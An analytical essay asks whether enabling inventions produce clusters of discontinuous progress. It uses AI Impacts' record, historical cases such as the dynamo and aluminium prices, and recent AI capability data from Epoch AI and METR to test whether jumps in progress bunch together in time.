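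These three events came 21, 30 and 34 years after the discovery of the yttrium compound. The 2017 magnet may have been a separate jump, since the older materials were close to their limit, but AI Impacts did not compile a series of magnet records to measure it against. The power cables have not transformed the grid. In The Quantum Insider's *University of Houston Physicists Break Superconductivity Temperature Record* (2026), Ching-Wu Chu, who co-discovered the yttrium compound, said that about 8 per cent of electricity is lost in transmission and spoke of the savings from superconductors as still to come.

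Particle accelerators also depend on strong magnets, and AI Impacts found no jump in any of three measures of their performance. Cuprates were unlikely to cause one, because the most powerful accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, steers its beams with magnets made of niobium-titanium, a superconductor from the 1960s that is much easier to make into wire than cuprates.

Work on raising the temperature at which materials superconduct has meanwhile continued, largely independently of these uses. Chu and Liangzi Deng published the current record at normal pressure, 151 K, in March 2026. James (2026), in *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record*, reports that the previous record, 133 K in 1993, came from the same mercury-based cuprate. Chu and Deng's team squeezed the material between diamonds and then released the pressure rapidly, which preserved a state that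 normally exists only under pressure. These samples are tiny, so the method is still far from producing cable.

### How many measures jumped

The table gives the number of measures for each of these inventions and for nuclear weapons, the Atlantic telegraph, the long-range aeroplane and the rocket, which AI Impacts also followed in more than one measure. Nearly identical measures, such as the speeds at which aeroplanes carried passengers and military payloads, are counted as one. Jumps are included whether or not they are robust.

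| Invention | Measures checked | Jumped | Did not jump | Too uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | 2 | 1 (books produced) | 0 | 1 (price of books) |
| Whitney's cotton gin | 2 | 1 (output per worker) | 0 | 1 (cost per value of cotton) |
| Penicillin | 4 | 0 | 3 (syphilis cases, deaths, effectiveness) | 1 (full cost of treatment) |
| Copper-oxide superconductors | 1 | 1 (temperature) | 0 | 0 |
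| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 1 (power by weight) | 1 (energy per dollar) | 0 |
| Atlantic telegraph | 2 | 1 (speed of a short message) | 1 (information carried times distance) | 0 |
| Long-range aeroplane | 2 | 1 (speed across the Atlantic) | 1 (airspeed) | 0 |
| Rocket | 3 | 3 (altitude, payload speed across the Atlantic, altitude reached by a person) | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 18 measures jumped, but that overstates how readily jumps spread, because the researchers looked for measures in which each invention might have caused one. It is more informative to take the inventions with a jump in one measure and count how many of their other measures also jumped. This excludes penicillin, which had no jump, and the superconductors, which have no second measure. The remaining six inventions had seven other measures in total, of which two jumped, three did not, and two are too uncertain to classify.

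The rocket accounts for both additional jumps. Its three measures all depend on a rocket's speed when its fuel runs out, so they are more closely related to each other than a bomb's weight and price are. Even so, the rocket's first jumps in these measures came in 1942, 1957 and 1961.

The measures that did not jump tend to be closer to what people wanted from the invention, such as cheap energy or a line that could carry many messages. The wider record shows the same pattern. AI Impacts classed six of its 38 metrics as measures of how well a product does its main job, and found only two jumps in them, neither large. This fits Grace's idea that steady effort on what people value most leaves less room for jumps. Poor data could also hide some jumps, particularly in costs, which are harder to reconstruct than heights or speeds.

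## Cheap electricity from the 1870s to 1900

An invention appears in the AI Impacts record only if someone chose to track a measure that it improved. AI Impacts chose none of its 38 trends to capture cheap electricity, and the jumps it found from the 1870s and 1880s concern things such as cathedral spires, the steamship Oregon and the Eiffel Tower. A cluster has a fairer chance of appearing if we start with one invention and examine the measures it should have improved. The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, is a good invention to try because economists often use electricity as their standard example of a general purpose technology.

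### How the dynamo made current cheap

Before the dynamo, anyone who wanted a strong current needed batteries, which make electricity by consuming metal. The American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum* describes the batteries that Charles Martin Hall, a young chemist in Ohio, had to build in the 1880s. Each cell had a zinc electrode in sulphuric acid, around a porous cup that held a carbon rod in nitric acid. Hall used up about a pound of zinc to make each ounce of aluminium.

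Batteries also limited the use of electric light. An arc lamp produces an intense light by passing current across a small gap between two carbon rods, and one opera production used one to represent the rising sun. Inventors had improved the lamp's mechanism by the 1850s, but according to *Steam and Electricity, Part 1* (2023), batteries were too expensive and wore out too quickly for wider use.

A dynamo needs no zinc. An engine turns a coil of wire between the poles of a magnet, and as the coil turns, the amount of magnetic field passing through it changes. This change drives a current around the wire:

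voltage = number of turns in the coil × rate of change of the magnetic field through it

The current in the coil would reverse every half turn, so a rotating switch swaps the connections each time to keep the output flowing one way. Early generators used permanent magnets, which were weak. In 1866 and 1867 several inventors independently found that the machine could power its own electromagnets. Iron keeps a trace of magnetism, so the first turns produce a small current. That current strengthens the electromagnets, which increases the current, and the process continues until the iron can hold little more magnetism. With a steam engine turning the coil, producing a large current now consumed coal instead of zinc.

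### The price of aluminium

Aluminium is the measure most likely to have jumped, because making it takes so much current. In 1886 Hall and the French scientist Paul Héroult each found that they could dissolve aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and separate the metal with electricity. Each aluminium atom takes three electrons to separate, so a pound of the metal takes at least 1,350 amperes for an hour, roughly a hundred times the current an electric kettle draws.

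Plunkert's *Aluminum*, a US Geological Survey price history, gives aluminum prices of $17 a pound for 1850, $9 for 1872, $8 for 1887 and $0.587 for 1895. AI Impacts started to study these prices but did not finish. Its *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) warns that its sources conflict seriously and that some of the figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

With that warning in mind, the record's own formula can still be applied. An exponential trend is the natural choice for a price, because the answer is then the same for dollars per pound as for pounds per dollar. Using natural logarithms (ln):

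earlier rate = ln(17 ÷ 8) ÷ 37 years = 0.0204 a year, or about 2 per cent

progress from 1887 to 1895 = ln(8 ÷ 0.587) = 2.61

size of jump = 2.61 ÷ 0.0204 − 8 years = about 120 years

This would make aluminium a large discontinuity, but the figure depends heavily on the earlier prices. Human Progress' *Stuff of progress pt 9* quotes the writer Matt Ridley, who put the price at $545 a pound in the 1880s. That cannot be right if aluminium cost $8 in 1887 and $9 fifteen years earlier. The same article says an older commercial process had already cut the price by more than 90 per cent, so the $545 may date from before that process. If it was the price in 1850, aluminium had been getting cheaper by about 11 per cent a year, and most of the jump disappears.

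| Assumed earlier trend | Size of jump |
|---|---|
| Steady percentage fall, 1872 to 1887 | 325 years |
| Steady percentage fall, 1850 to 1887 | 120 years |
| Steady fall in dollars, 1850 to 1887 | 22 years |
| Steady percentage fall, starting from $545 in 1850 | 15 years |

Of the four versions, the one that assumes a steady fall in dollars is the least sensible, because it implies that aluminium would have been free by about 1920. But all four pass the ten-year mark, and the case for a jump of some size is fairly good.

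A more serious problem is that Plunkert has no prices for 1888 to 1894. When AI Impacts does not know when in a gap progress happened, it assigns all of it to the end, which turns eight years of change into one event in 1895. If the price had instead fallen by about 28 per cent every year, the 120-year jump would become two small ones, of 15 years in 1888 and just over 10 in 1889. After that, the faster rate would have become part of the trend.

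The new process could not have produced the 1895 price without cheap current. At Hall's rate of consumption, batteries used sixteen pounds of zinc to make a pound of aluminium. To sell the metal at 59 cents a pound, a manufacturer using batteries would have needed zinc at under four cents a pound, even before paying for acid, ore or wages. Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes how two people arrived at the process at the same time. That also fits the importance of cheap current, because dynamos had by then given chemists a reason to look for uses of electricity that would have been too expensive with batteries.

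### The cost of light

Electric light is the most famous product of the dynamo, but its effect on the price of light was much slower. The economist William Nordhaus measured that price in hours of work. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives his figures for 1,000 lumen-hours, about what a candle produces in three days of continuous burning. That much light cost 5.4 hours of work in 1800 and 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes, in 1900. The price therefore fell by about 3 per cent a year over the century, and gas and kerosene account for much of that fall. In an interview broadcast by the radio station WFDD, Nordhaus seemed to doubt the presenter's description of the electric lamp as "the big one", replying, "Well, you might think so."

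An electric filament bulb of 1883 gave 2.6 lumens per watt, more than ten times the 0.25 of an early gas lamp. This measure might well contain a jump, but AI Impacts has not tracked it. Somebody did suggest it to them for a much later invention, the high-pressure sodium lamp. The bulb's figure leaves out the power station, which lost most of the energy in its coal, whereas a gas lamp burned its fuel on the spot. Customers also had to pay for the station and the wires. Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics, reports that electric light became cheaper than gas in Britain only in the 1920s.

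Light therefore behaved differently from the Atlantic speed records, where aeroplanes and missiles had to be able to cross an ocean before they counted. Companies could sell electric light from the start, even while it was expensive, and theatres and shops had reasons to buy it. Its price then fell gradually until it was slightly cheaper than gas. A technology that can compete on a metric while it is still worse than the leader will usually take the lead by a small margin, without a jump.

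The British data cannot rule out an abrupt fall in the price of lighting. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson reconstructed prices back to 1300 in *Seven centuries of energy services*, but the version in Our World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026) averages them over five years and across all the kinds of lamp in use, which would smooth out a sudden drop. The available evidence still suggests steady improvement. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports that electric lamps became five times as efficient between 1879 and 1913, a gain of nearly 5 per cent a year.

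The largest gains came after 1900. According to BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, a sixty-hour week of work bought ten days of light in 1900 and more than five months in 1920, about fifteen times as much. At the nineteenth century's rate, this gain would have taken some 85 years, so it looks like a jump of 65 years if all of it is assigned to 1920. If it is spread evenly over the two decades, no single year is more than about three years ahead of that rate. Our World in Data's *Lumen-hours per hour of labor from 1800* (2026), which reproduces Nordhaus's series, includes 1875, 1895 and 1920 but no dates in between, so it can't show whether the gain was sudden or gradual.

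### Motors in factories

Electric motors could be used in almost any factory, so manufacturing is a better place than light or aluminium to look for effects across many industries. Motors took even longer to spread there. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that electricity supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

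Paul David, an economic historian, had argued in earlier work that factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. As long as this equipment worked, replacing it did not pay. Many owners kept it and added electric motors, each of which turned a section of shaft for a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some energy but left the factory much as it was.

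The bigger savings came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Without shafts to hold up, the building could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could put the machines in the order the work moved through them, and an electrician could rewire one department without stopping the rest. But unit drive made most sense in a new building, and American firms did not build many new factories until the 1920s. By then electricity was also much cheaper, because large regional power stations had replaced small private plants and the real price of their power had fallen substantially from about 1914 to 1917.

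Growth in output per hour of work in American manufacturing then rose from about 1.5 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright call this a discontinuity, but they mean a change in the growth rate. Each year of the 1920s brought about 3.4 years of progress at the old rate, which is far too little to count as a jump in the AI Impacts sense.

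The breadth of the change is more striking than its speed. David and Wright divided manufacturing into 14 groups of industries. In 13 of them, productivity (counting capital and energy as well as labour) grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. The exception was transport equipment, which had done unusually well the decade before. The economist Arnold Harberger had compared growth from many unrelated local improvements to mushrooms, and growth with a common cause to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise. Growth in American manufacturing in the 1920s was clearly of the second kind. Industries that electrified more of their power also gained more output from their capital, which is some evidence that electricity was responsible.

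David and Wright attribute the surge both to electrification and to a change in the labour market. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wages of industrial workers rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

### Three measures, three dates

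Progress in aluminium, light and factory output looks more abrupt when the data have long gaps. The table compares two extreme assumptions about when the progress in a gap occurred, using the earlier rate of progress in each series as the trend. The first result assumes that all the progress occurred in the last year of the gap. The second assumes that it was spread evenly, and gives the largest lead over the trend in any one year.

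| Measure | Interval | All progress in the last year | Progress spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of aluminium | 1887–1895 | 120 years | 15 years |
| Light bought by an hour of work | 1900–1920 | 65 years | 3 years |
| Factory output per hour of work | 1919–1929 | 24 years | 2 years |

Whichever reading is used, only aluminium passes the ten-year test. Even on the generous reading, the jumps would fall in 1895, 1920 and 1929, too far apart to count as a cluster. The series support David's account of slow electrification much better than a burst of progress in the late nineteenth century. But there are only three series, and other uses of electricity, such as trams or copper refining, may have advanced faster.

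Much of the difference probably comes from what the dynamo had to replace. No large aluminium industry existed in 1886, so the first electric smelters had no valuable old plant to compete with and could be built around the new process. Electric light had to undercut gas companies whose pipes were already in the ground. Factory owners already had working engines and shafts, and buildings designed to support them. The effect of a general purpose technology can appear within a decade in a new industry, but may not appear in an established one until its equipment wears out.

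### Inventions that shared only the period

The energy historian Vaclav Smil has argued that important inventions were more concentrated from 1867 to 1914 than in any other period, with a peak in the 1880s. The economist Robert Gordon makes a similar claim about the late nineteenth century, which produced both electric power and the internal combustion engine. In his view, American living standards grew so fast until about 1970 because people were still working out the uses of these inventions, and most of them could happen only once.

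Electricity accounts for only part of such a list. The main exception is the petrol engine, which burns fuel inside a cylinder and which engineers developed from earlier gas engines. Some early engines lit the fuel with a flame or a hot tube, and others used a spark from a battery, so none of them needed the dynamo. Electricity mattered later, when manufacturers began to make cars in large numbers. Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913 needed machines arranged in the order of the work, and David and Wright point out that wires suited this layout better than shafts did.

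Important inventions of the period did not necessarily cause jumps, either. In *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, Sempere (2020) judged 50 technologies, mostly from encyclopaedia articles. He thought the internal combustion engine probably had no discontinuity, while aluminium had a big one in 1886. The Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and went into industrial use in 1913, has helped to feed much of humanity. Yet AI Impacts found that it used about 60 per cent less energy than a method from eight years earlier, an improvement that was not unusual for the time. AI Impacts has tentatively withdrawn its finding of no discontinuity while it looks into a problem with the data. It also has an unexamined report that undersea cable capacity per dollar rose more than a thousandfold around 1880. If that jump was real, it was in telegraphy, which ran on batteries.

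Sempere's dates also give a rough check on Smil's period, though there are too few for a statistical test. He dated a first big discontinuity in twelve of his technologies, and all but the one for printing fall between 1850 and 1984. Four are in Smil's period: aluminium in 1886, rockets in 1888, aviation in 1902 and cars in 1913. An even spread over those years would also put about four there. His list omits the dynamo and electric light, so it may undercount the inventions Smil had in mind.

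This evidence doesn't refute Smil or Gordon, because they write about when people invented things, while the measured series show when those inventions had large effects. Gordon's argument depends on a long delay between invention and effect. After the dynamo, aluminium took about twenty years to follow, and the surge in factory productivity took more than fifty.

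## Reasoning training in language models since 2024

Reasoning training, a newer way of improving language models, was followed within about a year by much better results in mathematics, science and programming, whereas cheap electricity took decades to spread from one industry to another. On timing alone, reasoning training looks more like the source of a cluster of jumps than anything in the AI Impacts record.

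Developers first train a language model, an AI system that produces text piece by piece, to predict the next piece in a vast collection of writing. In reasoning training, they then give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its working before it answers. When an attempt ends in a correct answer, training adjusts the model to make similar working more likely, which is a kind of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The model gradually learns to write longer working, breaking problems into steps and catching some of its own mistakes, so it also uses more computing power for each answer.

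OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. By the end of the year it had results for a successor, o3. According to 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?*, o3 scored 71.7 per cent on a test of real software engineering tasks, compared with 48.9 per cent for o1. It also scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems on which earlier leading models had not exceeded 2 per cent.

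### Whether progress sped up

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that each model has one level of capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

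Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. It can therefore compare models that never took the same test. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

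Epoch AI's first analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. A line with one bend fitted these records better than a straight line, rising by 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 points a year after it. The bent line still fitted better in 80 to 90 per cent of random resamples of the records, depending on the criterion.

The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the 90 per cent range ended in August 2024, also before that model. The method may explain why the bend appears too early for reasoning training to have caused it. The fit required the two halves of the line to meet, so it could represent a sudden step upwards only by bending early. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted separate lines instead and found a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models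 and 6 for others. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a step in September could well have produced a bend in the spring.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the same idea on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and compared how well they predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models were the best overall choice on three measures: the Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

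The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused on training models for these conditions, which might explain the result. But the data begin only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so an acceleration could easily go undetected.

### Computing power and other explanations

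More computing power could raise scores on every benchmark without any new method. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Comparing closely related models helps to separate the two explanations. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same foundation, 25 days later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about 18 per cent more computing power to train than V3. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, against 133.1 for V3, a gain that would have taken about a year at the pace of non-reasoning models. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model on the same day, and the reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher.

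Training compute therefore cannot explain most of the gap within these pairs. Computing power still matters, because a reasoning model uses more of it on each answer. Reasoning training makes that extra computing useful, so the two causes are hard to separate completely.

The faster growth since 2024 is weaker evidence for the effect of reasoning training than the initial step is. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also includes the effects of better data, larger budgets and other improvements since then. Popst suggested in an Alignment Forum comment that the acceleration might be temporary, because companies were expanding expensive methods from a very low starting point. He also thought it came at least 18 months too early to be caused by AI help with programming. Growth showed no sign of slowing by November 2026, when Anthropic's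 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Another objection is that the tests changed. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, the areas where reasoning models do best. The newer benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If the index does not fully correct for this, steady progress would seem to speed up when the new tests arrive.

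The essay's explanation also applies to METR's time horizons. METR combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress appears to quicken around when models finish the short set. The two series might then agree because they share a flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark that did not change, showed no acceleration, which also fits this explanation. The essay concedes that the same pattern would appear if the models really had improved faster.

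The initial step is probably real, but its size depends on which tests go into the index. Both versions of Qwen3 came out on the same day, so changes in the tests over time cannot explain the difference between them. Tests that favour reasoning could still exaggerate that difference.

### Time horizons in different subjects

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The original tasks were all in software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks in other subjects. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, the paper assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it did on METR's own tasks, so those estimates are rough.

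Horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and programming were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. METR could not estimate a meaningful horizon for questions about videos, because questions about longer videos were hardly more difficult.

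One would expect these similar rates if the same method was improving several subjects. However, METR did not test whether each subject sped up in late 2024, so the study is evidence of similar growth but not of simultaneous jumps. It is also hard to conclude much from the slow progress in driving, because driving systems differ from language models and driving may be harder to improve.

The first reasoning model, o1-preview, was only a small step up in METR's main series. In the figures that Epoch AI used for its first analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had one of 22 minutes in September. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, a gain of that size would take less than two months, but this one took almost three. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI does not count as a reasoning model, set the next record of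 30 minutes in October.

These estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small step. The 22-minute figure could plausibly have been anything from 12 to 41 minutes. Later estimates are even less precise. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

### One ability or many

If most benchmarks measure the same underlying ability, then when they rise together, that is one event counted several times, as Columbus's second voyage is in the AI Impacts record.

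Benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects. A mathematics test therefore predicts how models rank on a programming test almost as well as another programming test does.

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence, gives a similar result. It looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks and 96 model versions, counting different settings of the same model separately. A single component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in scores. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have accounted for little more than a twelfth. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation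 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models and ten benchmarks, but the two studies are not fully independent because both took their scores from the same leaderboard.

Older studies found a less dominant factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one study of 29 models identified three factors, the largest of which explained 33 per cent of the variation the benchmarks shared. Another found a general factor that explained 65.6 per cent of the variation in results. The size of the main factor evidently depends on the models, the tests and the statistical method.

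The common factor partly reflects improvement over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so two unrelated skills would appear connected if both improved every year. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. After he removed the effect of date, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of this fall is very uncertain, but on his best estimate the factor still accounted for most of the common variation.

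The benchmarks are not quite interchangeable, though. Zhu tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid professional or computer-based work from the other benchmarks. A single average explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors' advantage held for the simple linear methods that fitted best but reversed for methods based on decision trees. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component explained only about half of the variation. A second, much weaker component distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also warns that no single number can fully describe what a model can do.

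A strong common factor in benchmark scores could arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one ability underlies all the scores, so improving it raises them all. In the contingent case, many separate abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. The scores would look almost the same in both cases. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent case, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

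The gains from reasoning training came close together, and the paired models are fairly good evidence of a common cause. Whether the gains also meet the third condition for a cluster, that they be in different metric families, depends on the distinction between the deep and contingent cases. In the deep case, they are in the same family and the rise is a single event. In the contingent case, reasoning training is more like the rocket, which engineers had to apply separately to weapons and to research, so mathematics and programming could count as different families.

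On present evidence, they are probably closer to one family than two. Their scores are highly correlated, and both subjects suit reasoning training because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers. A convincing second family would need to come from less similar tasks, such as ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. No comparable results exist from before 2024, so nobody can say whether progress on this measure also sped up.

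### Ten years is too long for a fast trend

A cluster also needs jumps, and none of these gains comes near the ten years ahead of trend that AI Impacts requires for its record. The two AI trends in the record have no jump of that size either. One is the error rate in a yearly image recognition contest from 2010 to 2012. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, which led many researchers to take up deep learning. AlexNet was not ten years ahead of the trend in the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier progress to compare it with. The other trend, the rating of the best chess program, covers a much longer period and had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

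The record's formula gives a definite size for the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the Capabilities Index in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised the record to 130.0 by June 2024. The first reasoning model to set a record, o1-mini, reached 136.6 twelve weeks later:

earlier rate = (130.0 − 126.2) ÷ 1.27 years = 3.0 points a year

size of jump = (136.6 − 130.0) ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 years = about 2 years

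To count as a discontinuity, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161, which no model reached until April 2026.

Even two years may be too high an estimate, because it depends on a short stretch of the trend when progress was slow. The 4.7-point gap between Epoch AI's two lines equals only about nine months of progress by non-reasoning models. Another measure is how long a non-reasoning model took to catch up. GPT-4.5 passed o1-mini's score in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini's release. This comparison uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on whether every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement.

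Since then, faster progress has made a ten-year jump almost impossible. For several trends, the table lists the gain that would equal ten years of progress, with early twentieth-century bridge spans for comparison.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Longest bridge span, 1826 to 1929 | 12 feet a year | 120 feet, about 6 per cent of the record |
| Capabilities Index, non-reasoning models | 6 points a year | 60 points |
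| Capabilities Index, reasoning models | 14 points a year | 140 points |
| METR time horizon, slower pace | Doubles every 7 months | About 145,000 times as long |
| METR time horizon, faster pace | Doubles every 4 months | About a billion times as long |

A bridge could pass the test with a modest increase in length, but a language model would have to gain 140 points at once. The whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 was about 48 points and took more than three and a half years. Even at the slower pace, the time horizon would have had to jump from 19 minutes in June 2024 to tasks that take a person more than twenty years of full-time work. Existing benchmarks could not measure such an advance, because a model that far ahead would get nearly full marks on all of them.

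The record set in November 2026 looks small by this measure. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the highest score from 169 to 174. At 14 points a year, that is about four months of progress, even before subtracting the time since the previous record. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to earlier reasoning models, had predicted about 168 for that week, so the new model was about five months ahead of the trend.

Years of progress are still a useful measure of how much sooner a capability arrived than expected. But a small improvement can pass a fixed threshold of ten years if the trend is slow, while an enormous one can miss it if the trend is fast. For fast trends, it makes more sense to compare a new record with the usual scatter around the trend. In September 2024, Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the next non-reasoning record was about 127 to 138 points, which included o1-mini's score. By 17 December,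 when OpenAI released the full version of o1, the range was about 129 to 139. That model scored 142.7, above the range, although it was only about 16 months ahead of the trend. Fable 5.2 was just inside the corresponding range for reasoning models, which ended at about 174.

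## Whether the jumps bunch in time more than chance would produce

To test whether the jumps bunch in time, we can count every pair of jumps in the AI Impacts record and compare the number of close pairs with the number that chance alone would produce. This is fairer than searching the dates for close pairs, because anyone who searches will find some, such as the missile and the pellets of 1957, and will easily overlook distant pairs, such as the Paris Gun and the Burj Khalifa, which are 91 years apart.

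### Events that appear in several metrics

Repeated entries must be removed before testing whether the jumps bunch in time. The 88 jumps that AI Impacts found come from 63 events, and 18 of those events have more than one entry, which accounts for the 25 extra entries.

| Metric family | Events that jumped in more than one metric | Extra entries |
|---|---|---|
| Speed across the Atlantic | Columbus's second voyage, the Oregon, the 1919 flight, the Focke-Wulf Condor, the Lockheed Constellation | 6 |
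| Height of structures | The Djoser and Meidum pyramids, the Washington Monument, the Eiffel Tower, the Empire State Building, the Burj Khalifa | 12 |
| Ship size | The Great Eastern, HMS Warrior, five other Royal Navy ships | 7 |

No event jumped in two families. The R-7 came closest, because it set records for both speed and altitude, but its altitude was roughly on trend. The lack of overlap is only weak evidence against clusters, since most events are single machines, and a ship, for example, cannot set a record for bridge length. An enabling invention would more likely lead to several separate events with similar dates.

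The repeats would badly distort a test of those dates. The Empire State Building accounts for a jump in each of four metrics, so it alone would produce six pairs of simultaneous jumps.

### Close dates among the robust events

The robust events are the best ones to test, because the other jumps depend on unclear trends. Fourteen of the 15 fall between 1858 and 2009. The other is the Pyramid of Djoser, and including it would stretch the period to more than 4,600 years. Chance would then produce, on average, fewer than 0.1 pairs of events within a year of each other, so almost any modern coincidence would look very unlikely just because the record has so little from before 1800.

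Fourteen events make 14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91 pairs. Suppose that each event was equally likely to fall in any of n calendar years, whatever the dates of the others. Two events can then have n² equally likely combinations of years. In n of these, both fall in the same year, and in 2 × (n − d) of them they are d years apart. Adding up the combinations for every gap from zero to k years gives:

chance that two events are at most k years apart = ((2k + 1) × n − k × (k + 1)) ÷ n²

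The period from 1858 to 2009 has 152 calendar years. If each jump were equally likely to fall in any of them, the chance that two jumps would be at most one year apart is 454 ÷ 23,104, or just under 2 per cent. At that rate, 1.8 of the 91 pairs would be expected to be that close. The table gives the results for several gaps.

| Largest gap, in calendar years | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in the record |
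|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 7 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 22.9 | 16 |

The five pairs of jumps within a year of each other are the Great Eastern and the first Atlantic cable, the Paris Gun and the Atlantic flight, and the three pairs among the Fairey Delta 2, the R-7 and the pellets. There are more pairs this close than expected by chance, but the excess nearly disappears for pairs within five years, and there are slightly fewer pairs within ten years than expected.

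The pairs are not independent, because three events in two years make three close pairs. An exact calculation over all the ways 14 events can fall in 152 years allows for this, and gives a probability of about 3.6 per cent for five or more pairs within a year. That is just about significant by the usual 5 per cent standard.

Small changes undo this result. AI Impacts' list dates the R-7 to 1958 instead of 1957, which puts it two years after the Fairey Delta 2 and leaves four close pairs. Chance would produce at least that many about 10 per cent of the time. If the pellets fell back to Earth, as they probably did, only 13 events and three close pairs remain, and the probability is about 18 per cent. The one-year gap is also arbitrary. Five or ten years would be at least as natural for inventions that take time to spread, and neither shows much of an excess.

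Assuming an even spread also understates how many close pairs chance would produce if one period has more jumps than another, whether because of better data or faster progress. If the rate of jumps had risen by 1 per cent a year, chance would produce 2.1 pairs within a year of each other instead of 1.8. A smaller correction lowers the expected numbers, because the period was chosen to begin and end with an event. With one event fixed in 1858, another in 2009 and the remaining 12 spread evenly, chance would produce 1.6 pairs within one year and 10.5 within ten years, the latter very close to the ten pairs in the record.

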